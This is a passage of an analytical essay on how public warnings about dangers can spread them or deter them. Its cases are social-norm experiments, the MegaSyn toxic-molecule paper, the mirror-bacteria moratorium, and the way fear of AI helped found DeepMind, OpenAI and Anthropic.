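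The effects depended heavily on what people already believed. Cheeseman and Peiffer classed 57% of participants as pessimists because they saw corruption as extremely common. Among pessimists, the message about widespread corruption and the one about religious leaders each raised bribery by about 20 points, and the messages about government success and taxes raised it by an average of 12. Among everyone else, no message increased bribery, and the one about taxes reduced it by 15 points.

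These figures are less reliable than they look, because the researchers compared the readers of each message with the same 200 people who had read no message. Only about 114 of those 200 would have been pessimists. If those pessimists were unusually honest by chance, all five messages would wrongly appear to encourage bribery among pessimists. Players in the game also faced no risk of being caught.

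The messages did not change people's estimates of how common corruption was, so they can't have worked by informing anyone. More likely, the messages reminded pessimists of a belief they already held. This fits the theory that a norm affects behaviour when someone is thinking about it, and it means that a warning can affect an audience even if it contains nothing new.

But the message about religious leaders casts doubt on the advice that campaigners should stress disapproval. It did almost as much harm as the message about widespread corruption, even though it was all about disapproval. Perhaps a request not to steal works in a park where few people steal, while in Lagos any mention of corruption made pessimists think of everyone who paid bribes. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

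Experiments elsewhere have had mixed results. Cheeseman and Peiffer describe a survey of more than 4,000 people in Costa Rica, in which people who read that corruption was growing were more likely to say they would bribe a police officer. In Papua New Guinea, a message that presented corruption as a local problem made people more in favour of reporting it, while three other messages had no effect. Cheeseman and Peiffer also say that posters in a South African town did not change people's willingness to bribe, although that study's subtitle is *Social Nudges on Posters Can Help to Reduce Bribery*.

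Telling people that bad behaviour is rarer than they think does not reliably help either. Campo and Cameron (2006), in *Differential Effects of Exposure to Social Norms Campaigns*, showed 393 American students messages about other students' drinking. Most students moved their estimates towards the figure they were given, but their attitudes changed only slightly and not always in the desired direction. A briefing by SOC ACE (2024), a research programme on organised crime and corruption, advises campaigners to choose messages for specific audiences because a message's effects depend heavily on who receives it.

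### From petty offences to rare attacks

Many people are tempted to take a souvenir or pay a small bribe, and few consider either a grave crime, so making the act seem slightly more normal can change their decision. Someone considering mass murder has much stronger objections to overcome, or has already overcome them, so a vague sense that other people do it is unlikely to change theirs. That sense would also be hard to create, since nobody can truthfully warn that many people are releasing plagues.

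Al-Zawahiri traced al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons to its enemies' fears, not to a belief that other groups were making them. We can therefore learn very little from the Petrified Forest signs about why al-Qaeda became interested.

Two prevention programmes suggest that a warning can make even a serious act seem more normal when some of the audience is already vulnerable. Cialdini and colleagues cite a suicide prevention programme in New Jersey that told teenagers how many adolescents killed themselves. Afterwards, participants were more likely to see suicide as a possible solution to their own problems, though this result concerns attitudes rather than deaths. In another programme, young women described their eating disorders to students, who then showed more symptoms than before.

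Governments are probably more open to this influence than terrorist groups, because a defence ministry compares itself with a few others. Ishii made such a comparison when he argued for a germ weapons unit. But reports of rivals' weapons also frighten officials, who may then build a weapon they still find abhorrent.

Stressing disapproval may work even less well on determined attackers than it did in Lagos. The request in the park presumably worked because visitors cared what others thought of them, but a terrorist group may welcome its enemies' condemnation. Cialdini and colleagues also recommend presenting the unwanted act as rare. Officials could have done this truthfully in the late 1990s, when very few terrorist groups had tried to make biological weapons. We can't tell from these experiments whether that would have discouraged al-Qaeda, and it might have encouraged a group that wanted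 to be the first to succeed.

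## Scientists who publish a danger and withhold the method: toxic molecules and mirror bacteria

The scientists behind two recent warnings thought about misuse before they published. In 2022, staff at a small American drug company reported that their software had proposed thousands of toxic molecules in a few hours, but the company chose not to release the list of molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Nobody yet knew how to make them, so the scientists had no working method to withhold and mainly had to decide whether to draw attention to the subject at all.

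### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in North Carolina, uses artificial intelligence to look for new drugs, mostly for rare diseases. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a 2021 conference about how people might misuse its technology. Neither Sean Ekins, the chief executive, nor Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had thought about this before.

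The company's program, MegaSyn, invents molecules and normally avoids any that it predicts will be toxic. Urbina reversed this setting so that it favoured toxic molecules. In less than six hours it listed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than VX. The company didn't make or test any of them, and it didn't use the software to narrow the list. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist quoted in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, thought the two men were right to stop once they had demonstrated the threat.

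They then had to decide whether to tell anyone. Ekins thought people needed to know, because the tools and data were already public and someone else might have done the same. But he and Urbina also saw the danger that brb243 would soon call spirit hazard. "We could inspire instead of prevent," Urbina recalled in the Radiolab episode *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022).

They published their paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory as co-authors. It outlined what they had done and how quickly, but left out the list of new molecules and the details of the method, which the journal's reviewers could see. According to Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of lecture slides, Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before the authors submitted it. The editor and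 reviewers then cut details the authors had left in. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the authors.

White House officials asked for a briefing that month, and at the end of it they asked for the list. Ekins refused, as he had refused other scientists. He told Radiolab that chemists with the list would try to work out which molecules were easiest to make, and he did not want to be responsible for that. Szilard's warning in 1939 had also gone to the White House, on the assumption that an elected government was a safe audience. Ekins did not assume this, and the American government was better able to use the list than almost anyone else who might have asked for it.

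Withholding the list dealt with the data hazard but not the idea hazard, and Ekins admitted that the article itself told people how to do it. But the idea was not much of a secret. In *A different shade of grey*, a sympathetic but critical response, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) called the experiment "trivial genius", because almost anyone who designs drugs by computer already knew that software for avoiding toxicity could also be used to find toxic molecules.

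### From a list to a weapon

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, found the paper "a little bit too alarmist". She told Radiolab that if a chemical weapon were a cake, the company had only a list of ingredients. Somebody would still have to make the molecule, which is hard even for chemicals that people have made before. Scientists who tried to make known agents more harmful by altering them slightly very often failed.

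Margaret Kosal, quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, added that a new molecule would be harder to handle than a known one because nobody has studied its properties. Drug companies face the same difficulty. Audrey Kurth Cronin, quoted by Peter Bergen in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), points out that they generate candidate drugs by the same method, and few out of millions are good enough to put into production.

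Von Csefalvay doubted that anyone would want the new molecules. Software can't reliably predict whether a chemist could make a molecule at a reasonable cost, and weapons designers care about more than toxicity. They also have no need for anything deadlier than VX. Radiolab's presenter described the new molecules as incurable, but von Csefalvay argued that existing antidotes to nerve agents should work just as well against new ones of the same type.

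Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, accepted part of this criticism. They called the experiment a wake-up call, but noted that using existing routes to traditional chemical weapons would be easier than establishing new ones. Invernizzi co-wrote both papers, so this was partly a concession by someone who had issued the warning.

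The critics did not show that the experiment was meaningless. Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the creation of a weapon. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, seems about right in its narrower conclusion that the experiment showed how easily someone could turn drug-design software to a harmful purpose, but not that any particular new molecule was toxic.

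The effect of keeping the list secret depends on who might have wanted it. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* divides potential misusers into laypeople, committed small groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and states. A layperson could not make the molecules, and a state could probably recreate the data and software. Secrecy therefore mattered mainly for groups like Aum, which had chemists and money but might have wasted years on bad candidates without the list, though even they would have found a recipe for an old nerve agent far more useful.

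### What the publicity attracted

The *Economist*, the *Washington Post*, the BBC and many others covered the paper. Much of the coverage repeated the number and the speed but left out the uncertainty. OECD's *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, includes the word "potential", but a hurried reader could miss it. Radiolab promised recipes in its title, though in the episode Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explained why the results were not recipes. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* complained of the hyperbole in such discussions.

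The headlines were probably more hazardous than the paper. Like the warnings that al-Zawahiri noticed, they made a weapon sound easy to produce, because a large audience read that an ordinary computer could invent chemical weapons overnight. Critics offered some protection by explaining that the difficult part comes after a molecule is invented, but fewer people will have read their replies.

Besides the White House, Ekins recorded contact from the FBI, the Australia Group (an association of countries that coordinate controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons) and the American agency that works to reduce threats from weapons of mass destruction. Companies, institutes and government bodies also proposed collaborations and business ideas. In 2023 the State Department sponsored a trip to Brazil. This is empowerment in brb243's sense, but most of the named organisations work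 on preventing attacks or understanding the risk.

No evidence has come to light that the paper inspired anyone to attempt an attack. Bergen's article, which reviews terrorists' experiments with such weapons up to September 2026, discusses the MegaSyn experiment and mentions no group that copied it. This is mildly reassuring at best, because people with bad intentions had no reason to telephone Ekins and so would not appear in his record. The scientists who asked for the list seem to have been curious, but he could judge that only from what they told him.

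The benefits are also hard to demonstrate. The authors suggested that companies vet users, control access to their models and give science students more training in ethics. But MegaSyn resembles software that anyone can download, so controlling access to one company's program would achieve little. Von Csefalvay feared that alarm would lead to rules that hindered useful research without stopping a determined state. In his slides, Ekins credits the paper with getting more people to think about misuse, but he also asks, "should it have even happened?"

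### Bacteria built from mirror-image molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Existing life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once, so people would have to build it.

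Living things often recognise one another's molecules by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out that such a bacterium would spread like an invasive species through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also doubted that drugs or resistant crops could stop it, because nobody could deploy them across the whole natural world.

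Scientists infer all of this from what they know about ordinary bacteria and individual mirror molecules. Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, and its unusual chemistry could also be a handicap. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, British government advisers pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but make it worse at some ways of infecting ordinary cells. On the day of the warning, McCarty and Moorhouse concluded in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the risks were uncertain but that it would be best not to find out.

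The case for caution is strong because people would give up little by not creating mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, since the body finds them hard to break down, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues therefore argued that nobody should create mirror life without compelling evidence that it was safe.

### Why the scientists spoke early

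Their article does not discuss whether silence would have been safer. It argues for speaking because mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances, so there was an opportunity to prevent the danger before it existed. An essay by two of the authors in Think Global Health gives a range of 10 to 30 years, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard.

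Silence would have been risky, because some well-meaning scientists were already working towards mirror life. Katarzyna Adamala, the article's first author, had worked on creating mirror cells before she came to fear the consequences, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most of her co-authors had also doubted the danger at first. A private campaign might have persuaded the few researchers involved at the time, but it could not have reached students who would take up the idea ten years later, or given a funding agency a public reason to reject their proposals.

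Earlier writers had already discussed the dangers of mirror life, though nobody had analysed them thoroughly, so the article was more of an attention hazard than an idea hazard. In it, two Nobel laureates and many other prominent scientists told a wide audience that this neglected subject might be one of the most dangerous in biology.

In Think Global Health, two authors acknowledge that an extremist group seeking as much harm as possible might pursue mirror bacteria. They find it hard to imagine why anyone else would, since the bacteria would not spare their makers. That would make mirror bacteria less attractive to al-Qaeda, which claimed to be defending Muslims, than anthrax was, but it would not deter a group with an apocalyptic ideology.

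The scientists also released a technical report of about 300 pages on how feasible it was to create mirror bacteria and what obstacles remained. Such an analysis helps officials decide which steps to control, but it might also help someone plan how to overcome the obstacles. A vaguer warning would have been safer in that respect but much less convincing, especially to researchers being asked to abandon their own goals.

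Their warning was better than the American warnings of the 1990s in one important way, because they emphasised how hard mirror bacteria would be to create as well as how destructive they might be. Adamala did tell Scientific American that mirror life was "not science fiction anymore" and that she could list the steps required, but nobody who read the article carefully could conclude that a few thousand dollars and a specialist would be enough to begin.

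### What had happened by late 2026

In February 2025, researchers, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, and nearly 100 of them joined the authors in a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. This amounts to a voluntary moratorium with no end date. In their Think Global Health essay that spring, the two authors wrote that, as far as their group knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

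If so, the warning succeeded unusually quickly. But this is the group's own assessment, and anyone who wanted to continue in secret would have had good reason not to tell them. The speed is less surprising because few scientists had this goal and some of them had helped write the warning.

The discussion continued at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, with further meetings planned in Manchester and Singapore. The American National Academies began an independent study. By 2026, according to kz24.news, the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General had warned that self-replicating mirror cells could be catastrophic in some scenarios. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. The National University of Singapore held an international conference on the subject on 28 September.

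Progress on binding rules is less clear. Adamala and colleagues asked funders to announce that they would not support work intended to create mirror bacteria. Some funders signed the Asilomar statement, but in 2026 the *Economist* was still urging countries to agree not to pay for such work, which suggests there was no general agreement. It also proposed controls on orders for unusual biochemical components and limits on AI systems that could assist with the research. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also called for global rules and for screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

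John Glass, who co-wrote the original warning, has said that nearly all scientists oppose creating mirror life. But Ireland (2026) reports in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that preventing it is harder than that agreement suggests. Some laboratories make individual mirror molecules for good reasons, and others are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Advances in both fields would make a mirror bacterium easier to build. Adamala and colleagues still want most of this work to continue, but they would stop short of making certain large components, such as a complete mirror genome. Two authors writing in Think Global Health admit that it is unclear what the rules on such components should be or how anyone would enforce them.

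As with the toxic molecules, there is no public evidence that the warning has led anyone to pursue mirror bacteria as a weapon. The recorded interest has come from scientists, journalists and officials. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) treats the subject as a strange and alarming possibility, which is typical of the press coverage. But by late 2026 the warning was less than two years old, and nobody could yet have acted on an interest in mirror bacteria. If the warning has inspired a dangerous group, the evidence may not appear for decades.

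### Before and after the capability exists

A warning about something nobody can yet do can stop the capability from arising, which the MegaSyn paper could not do. Suppose that, without a warning, there is a 40% chance that scientists create a mirror bacterium by some future date and, if they do, a 5% chance that somebody misuses it. The overall chance of misuse is 2%. Now suppose that a warning makes bad actors more interested, raising the chance of misuse after creation from 5% to 10%, but also dissuades enough scientists to cut the chance of creation to 10%. The overall chance of misuse falls to 1%.

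With drug-design software, the first number is already 100%. If publicity doubles the chance of misuse from 5% to 10%, the overall risk doubles, unless the warning leads to controls that keep at least half of would-be misusers away from the software. These numbers are invented, but a defender of the warning by Adamala and colleagues has to believe that the norm against creating mirror life reduces the chance of its creation by a larger factor than publicity increases the desire to misuse it. A defender of the warning by Urbina and his co-authors has to believe that it will lead to controls on tools that are already widely available, or hope that it interests almost no one who could make the molecules.

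The possibility of an accident strengthens the case for the mirror-life warning. A well-meaning laboratory could release a mirror bacterium by mistake, and scientists who decide not to build one remove that risk. A list of toxic molecules on an encrypted computer could not cause such an accident.

Norms that scientists agree on, as they did at Asilomar, can keep the means of building a mirror bacterium even from extremists who reject those norms. This is because, for now, an extremist group could not build one alone and would depend on well-funded laboratories to solve the main problems first. The norms will protect less well if research for other purposes solves the same problems.

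States are harder to restrain because they can pay for the research themselves. A government might treat other countries' restraint as an opportunity, as Ishii reportedly did, but it would have less to gain, since it could not protect its own crops and people from mirror bacteria. Fear of a rival might be more dangerous than hope of an advantage. Research on detecting mirror bacteria or defending against them could make other governments suspect a secret weapons programme, much as precautions between the wars did. To avoid such suspicion, Adamala and colleagues recommended that any research on defences take place openly and internationally, without making mirror bacteria or the main components needed to build them.

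## Warnings about AI and the founding of AI companies

Several people who feared powerful artificial intelligence founded companies to build it, whereas Katarzyna Adamala stopped working towards mirror cells after she came to fear what they might do. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that people had gone into the business to make AI safer, but that "the net effect might have been to accelerate capabilities far more".

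Warnings could have had this effect for several reasons. A warning that AI might wipe out humanity implies that AI could be extraordinarily powerful, which interests ambitious people. Warnings also bring together researchers and rich people who take the idea seriously when hardly anyone else does. And a listener who believes that somebody will build the technology regardless may decide that it should be someone careful.

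Nothing suggests that any of the founders wanted to hurt people, so this isn't a case of warnings inspiring bad actors. Any harm could come from an accident, misuse by somebody else, or a race that leaves too little time for precautions. In the formula for spirit hazard, "use" has to mean building the technology. The founders deny that building it does more harm than good. Bradshaw expected this kind of dispute whenever someone claims that true information has led people to act badly.

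### DeepMind and its first investors

In 2010 Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can do. Legg recalled on *DeepMind*, their company's podcast, that the idea was then "lunatic fringe" and that other researchers would roll their eyes and walk away.

The people around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, did take it seriously. Yudkowsky thought that AI could be immensely powerful and might destroy humanity. He hosted an annual conference on the subject, the Singularity Summit, which the investor Peter Thiel funded. Hassabis met Thiel there, according to LittleSis, a database of links between influential people. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023), a New York Times history of the industry, reports that Yudkowsky introduced them. Hassabis had spent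 a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major backers.

So Yudkowsky's circle did help DeepMind get started, mainly by giving its founders access to an investor. This is empowerment in brb243's sense. It is less clear that fear of AI persuaded Thiel to invest. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, he was comfortable investing partly because the company was so contrarian. Legg came to believe that AGI was coming through an optimistic book rather than a warning. He told Patel that he formed his expectations in about 2001 after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades.

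Elon Musk's investment is a clearer case. In about 2012 he told Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX, his rocket company, that he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk hadn't thought of that danger. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the creation of the technology, according to Metz and colleagues. The story may have been embellished over years of retelling, but if it is roughly right, Hassabis's warning about AI quickly brought money to his own AI company.

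Hassabis had told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when large companies began paying huge sums for AI researchers. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did, but would not accept their conditions, which were a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. The founders sold to Google for $650 million. They evidently meant what they had said about the danger, since they turned down more money because of it. But the sale also put a company trying to build AGI inside one of the richest corporations in the world.

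### The emails behind OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

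He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", which could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. He added that they would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

This is good evidence of how the argument went in private, before Altman had a company to defend, but weaker evidence of what moved him, since he was pitching a project to a rich man and had reason to choose arguments that Musk would like. Altman suggested the project more than a month before the quarrel that, in a popular story, led Musk to build his own lab. Metz and colleagues begin their history with that quarrel, in July 2015, when Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. They write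 that Musk built the lab because he was angry at losing DeepMind and convinced that Page was wrong. The quarrel may have made Musk readier to fund the project Altman had already suggested.

Fear of AI was mixed with fear of Google. In an email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2023 he said OpenAI had begun as a "counterweight to Google" (Fortune, 2023). Someone who mainly fears that one company will control a superintelligent machine has a much better reason to compete than someone who fears that any such machine would escape human control, since the latter gains little by building a second one.

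The founders also wanted the world to see them as serious competitors. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to emails quoted in Fortune (2024). By OpenAI's account, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave just over $90 million in total. A rival that believed the announcement would have thought OpenAI several times better funded than it was.

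Altman has given Yudkowsky some of the credit for OpenAI, calling him "critical in the decision" to start it, as Alton recounts in *The end is nigh*. Farrell (2025) writes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. When Altman posted a selfie with him in February 2023, TIME notes, Yudkowsky had spent more than two decades arguing that powerful AI could, and probably would, kill everyone. Founders seldom say so plainly that a person known for warnings influenced them, but the compliment was also rather convenient, because it makes one of OpenAI's harshest critics partly responsible for the company. Altman's 2015 email to Musk does not mention Yudkowsky.

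### The case for a careful builder

Altman's reasoning resembles Szilard's in 1939, although Altman feared a company rather than Nazi Germany. The argument is respectable because, if someone is bound to build a dangerous machine, it is better for a careful person to build it, and researchers who stay out for moral reasons leave the work to people with fewer scruples.

This argument depends on two assumptions, and small changes to either can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a careless company is certain to build AGI and would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Then a careful company, with a 10% chance, enters and is equally likely to finish first. If only the winner can cause a catastrophe, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk returns to 20%.

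The other assumption is that nobody can stop the technology. If there were a one in four chance that the careless company would give up or a government would stop it, the risk without a competitor would be only 15%. A careful company whose entry made AGI certain would then not reduce the risk even if nobody hurried, and would increase it if anyone did.

The founders soon doubted whether they could trust one another with AGI. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one. But the company structure under negotiation would let Musk end up with absolute control of the AGI, and they thought it a bad idea to give him the chance to become a dictator too. They told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and admitted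 that they had let the prospect of financial returns within two or three years drive their own decisions.

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to take control of it, and in 2019 OpenAI raised $1 billion from Microsoft through a new for-profit company. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models, thought the deal was making OpenAI too commercial. According to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, and left when it refused. In 2021 about 15 of them founded Anthropic, which planned to build AI under very tight controls. Two years later Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, which OpenAI's founders had set out to beat.

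Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. TIME, quoted by the University of Toronto (2024), called it "at least the third AI company" whose founders believed they could build superintelligent AI more safely than their competitors, after OpenAI and Anthropic. Each group may have been right about its competitors, but those competitors carried on, so each new company increased the number of companies trying to build it.

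In November 2023, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, defended Altman's record on safety as "far from perfect" but far better than that of whoever would probably have run the company in his place. Achiam (2023) declared a financial interest, but also said that in 2019 he had firmly opposed commercialising AI because he feared what the incentives would do to OpenAI. He was right to compare Altman with the likely alternative. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI may have done a great deal of good if the alternative was an AGI project at a hedge fund or an advertising company with no interest in safety. However, nobody can observe how those other projects would have behaved.

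### Would the money have come anyway?

The strongest argument against blaming the warnings is that AI was about to become valuable whatever anyone said about its dangers. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton held an auction instead, and stopped it at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

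The winning bid was about twenty times what Thiel and his firm had first put into DeepMind two years earlier. Baidu, Google and Microsoft were bidding because the program worked, and nothing in the account by Metz and colleagues suggests that fear of AI played any part. DeepMind also bid but dropped out quickly as the price rose. According to the review of *The Infinity Machine*, Thiel had decided by the end of that year against investing more in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and mainstream.

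Legg made a similar argument when talking to Patel. He said DeepMind had probably "sped things up a bit", but that researchers often find that someone else is about to publish the same idea. He pointed out that ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition programs, did much to attract investment, and that DeepMind had nothing to do with it.

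This accounts well for the growth of deep learning, the method behind Hinton's program, but less well for the pursuit of AGI. A company can make a lot of money from image recognition without trying to build a machine that matches the human brain. DeepMind was trying to build one when most scientists found that aim embarrassing, and its successes made the aim respectable. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected. Legg conceded that the win changed some people's minds.

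OpenAI also seems to have sped up its competitors. As late as 2022, Microsoft founder Bill Gates doubted that large language models could work. He had said he would remain sceptical until one passed an advanced biology exam. In August that year, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 59 of 60 questions correctly in front of him. His doubts suggest that, without OpenAI, other companies might have waited longer before spending billions on such models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, Google rushed out its own chatbot.

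The warnings therefore probably had some effect on the timing, and a larger one on who led the field. A reasonable guess is that they brought today's systems forward by a few months to a few years. The effect is hard to estimate because each step below was only partly due to warnings. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first investor, Google's purchase of DeepMind helped prompt the founding of OpenAI, and a dispute within OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic. But Google bought DeepMind after Page saw its software play Atari games, and Microsoft had commercial reasons to fund OpenAI.

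### Safety research and regulation

The same warnings also led to most of the early work on preventing the danger. Yudkowsky was one of the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Legg said that researchers were at first reluctant to join it. DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, had already published on the subject, but he would agree only to part-time work because he feared that giving up his other research would damage his career. Legg believes DeepMind gave the field some credibility by hiring such people and publishing their papers.

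That benefit could outweigh the harm. If AGI would have arrived at roughly the same time anyway, a few extra years of safety research would be worth a small acceleration. But the benefit depends on companies using the researchers' findings and having enough time to do so. When Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, Legg said he didn't know.

In 2011 he had already worried about the effect of warnings on a wider audience. He thought awareness of the risks was too low, but called awareness a double-edged sword. He feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

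Public awareness rose sharply in 2023. Altman and hundreds of other executives and scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Jacobs, 2023). The statement gave people who wanted regulation a strong argument, since the companies' own leaders now agreed that the danger was real. It also advertised how powerful those leaders expected their products to become.

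In his farewell address of January 2025, President Joe Biden warned that without safeguards AI could create new threats, but insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said, "we want to win against China". Altman, who had offered in 2015 to support all regulation, now asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these remarks, argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home.

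### Talk of a race with China

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in 2018 that a narrative of nations racing for AI supremacy creates risks of its own, in addition to those of a real race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their paper and explains why a race could be harmful even if it is "a mere narrative". People who believe they are in a race will treat precautions as delays and other countries' researchers as opponents, so they will take less care and have fewer conversations that might correct the belief.

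Some people in the West fear that China or Russia could use AI to bring about a dystopia. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the existence of such views "could itself be a risk" if they add to a sense of an arms race, because a cold war over AI would make physical conflict more likely and divert resources from other dangers.

In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote more bluntly that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this passage in its case for averting such a race. A similar critique in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that many prominent people who promote the story stand to gain from it through investment or looser rules. On this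 view, the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

The story has been useful to those companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how OpenAI opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by claiming that they would hurt America's chances against China. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do, which is the careful builder argument applied to countries instead of companies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the following year the government put the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.

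However, China's 2017 plan for AI aimed to make the country a global technology superpower. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a one-trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. None of this shows that China was racing towards superintelligence, because a government can want better factories, better weapons and a larger share of the market without believing that a single machine will determine who rules the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about that belief, and the evidence against his claim is weaker than American speeches suggest.

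But a fiction of this kind may come true. Steed's dubious documents helped prepare Britain for a real germ weapons programme, and Chinese officials can easily read the AI Action Plan too. By October 2025, NBC News was reporting that China had started to talk about superintelligence. It is unknown whether American rhetoric contributed to this, since the technology's progress alone would have given China a reason.

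People who warned about AI are only partly to blame for this. American politicians were already competing with China over trade, computer chips and military power, and would probably have talked about an AI race even if they had never heard of Yudkowsky. But the warnings did help establish the idea that the winner might gain overwhelming power. Many of the people who issued them concluded that no country should race to build a machine that none could control, but listeners could accept the claim about power and ignore the one about control.

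### Talking about values instead of harm

brb243 had some advice for people who discuss AI safety. They should concentrate on the problem of giving AI universal moral values, and say less about the great harm that AI could cause. The thought is sensible enough. If talk of catastrophe makes AI sound like a weapon worth having, talk of ethics might interest a gentler audience and make responsibility seem normal.

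The history of these companies gives little support for this. Altman did not mention extinction in his email to Musk. He proposed a technology that would belong to the world, and the founders later described their purpose as making the future good. People who think a technology will carry somebody's values have a strong reason to make sure those values are their own. The AI Now Institute, a research group quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, observed that Americans commonly justify the urgency of beating China by assuming that the United States would give its AI better values.

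Work on values can also require more powerful machines. Legg told Patel that a "profoundly ethical" AI would need an excellent understanding of the world and of ethics, and very good reasoning. When Patel suggested that much of this would come with more powerful models, Legg agreed that it was "actually a capabilities thing to some extent". He may be right, but a company that accepts this has an ethical reason to build more powerful models, which it already wanted to do for profit.

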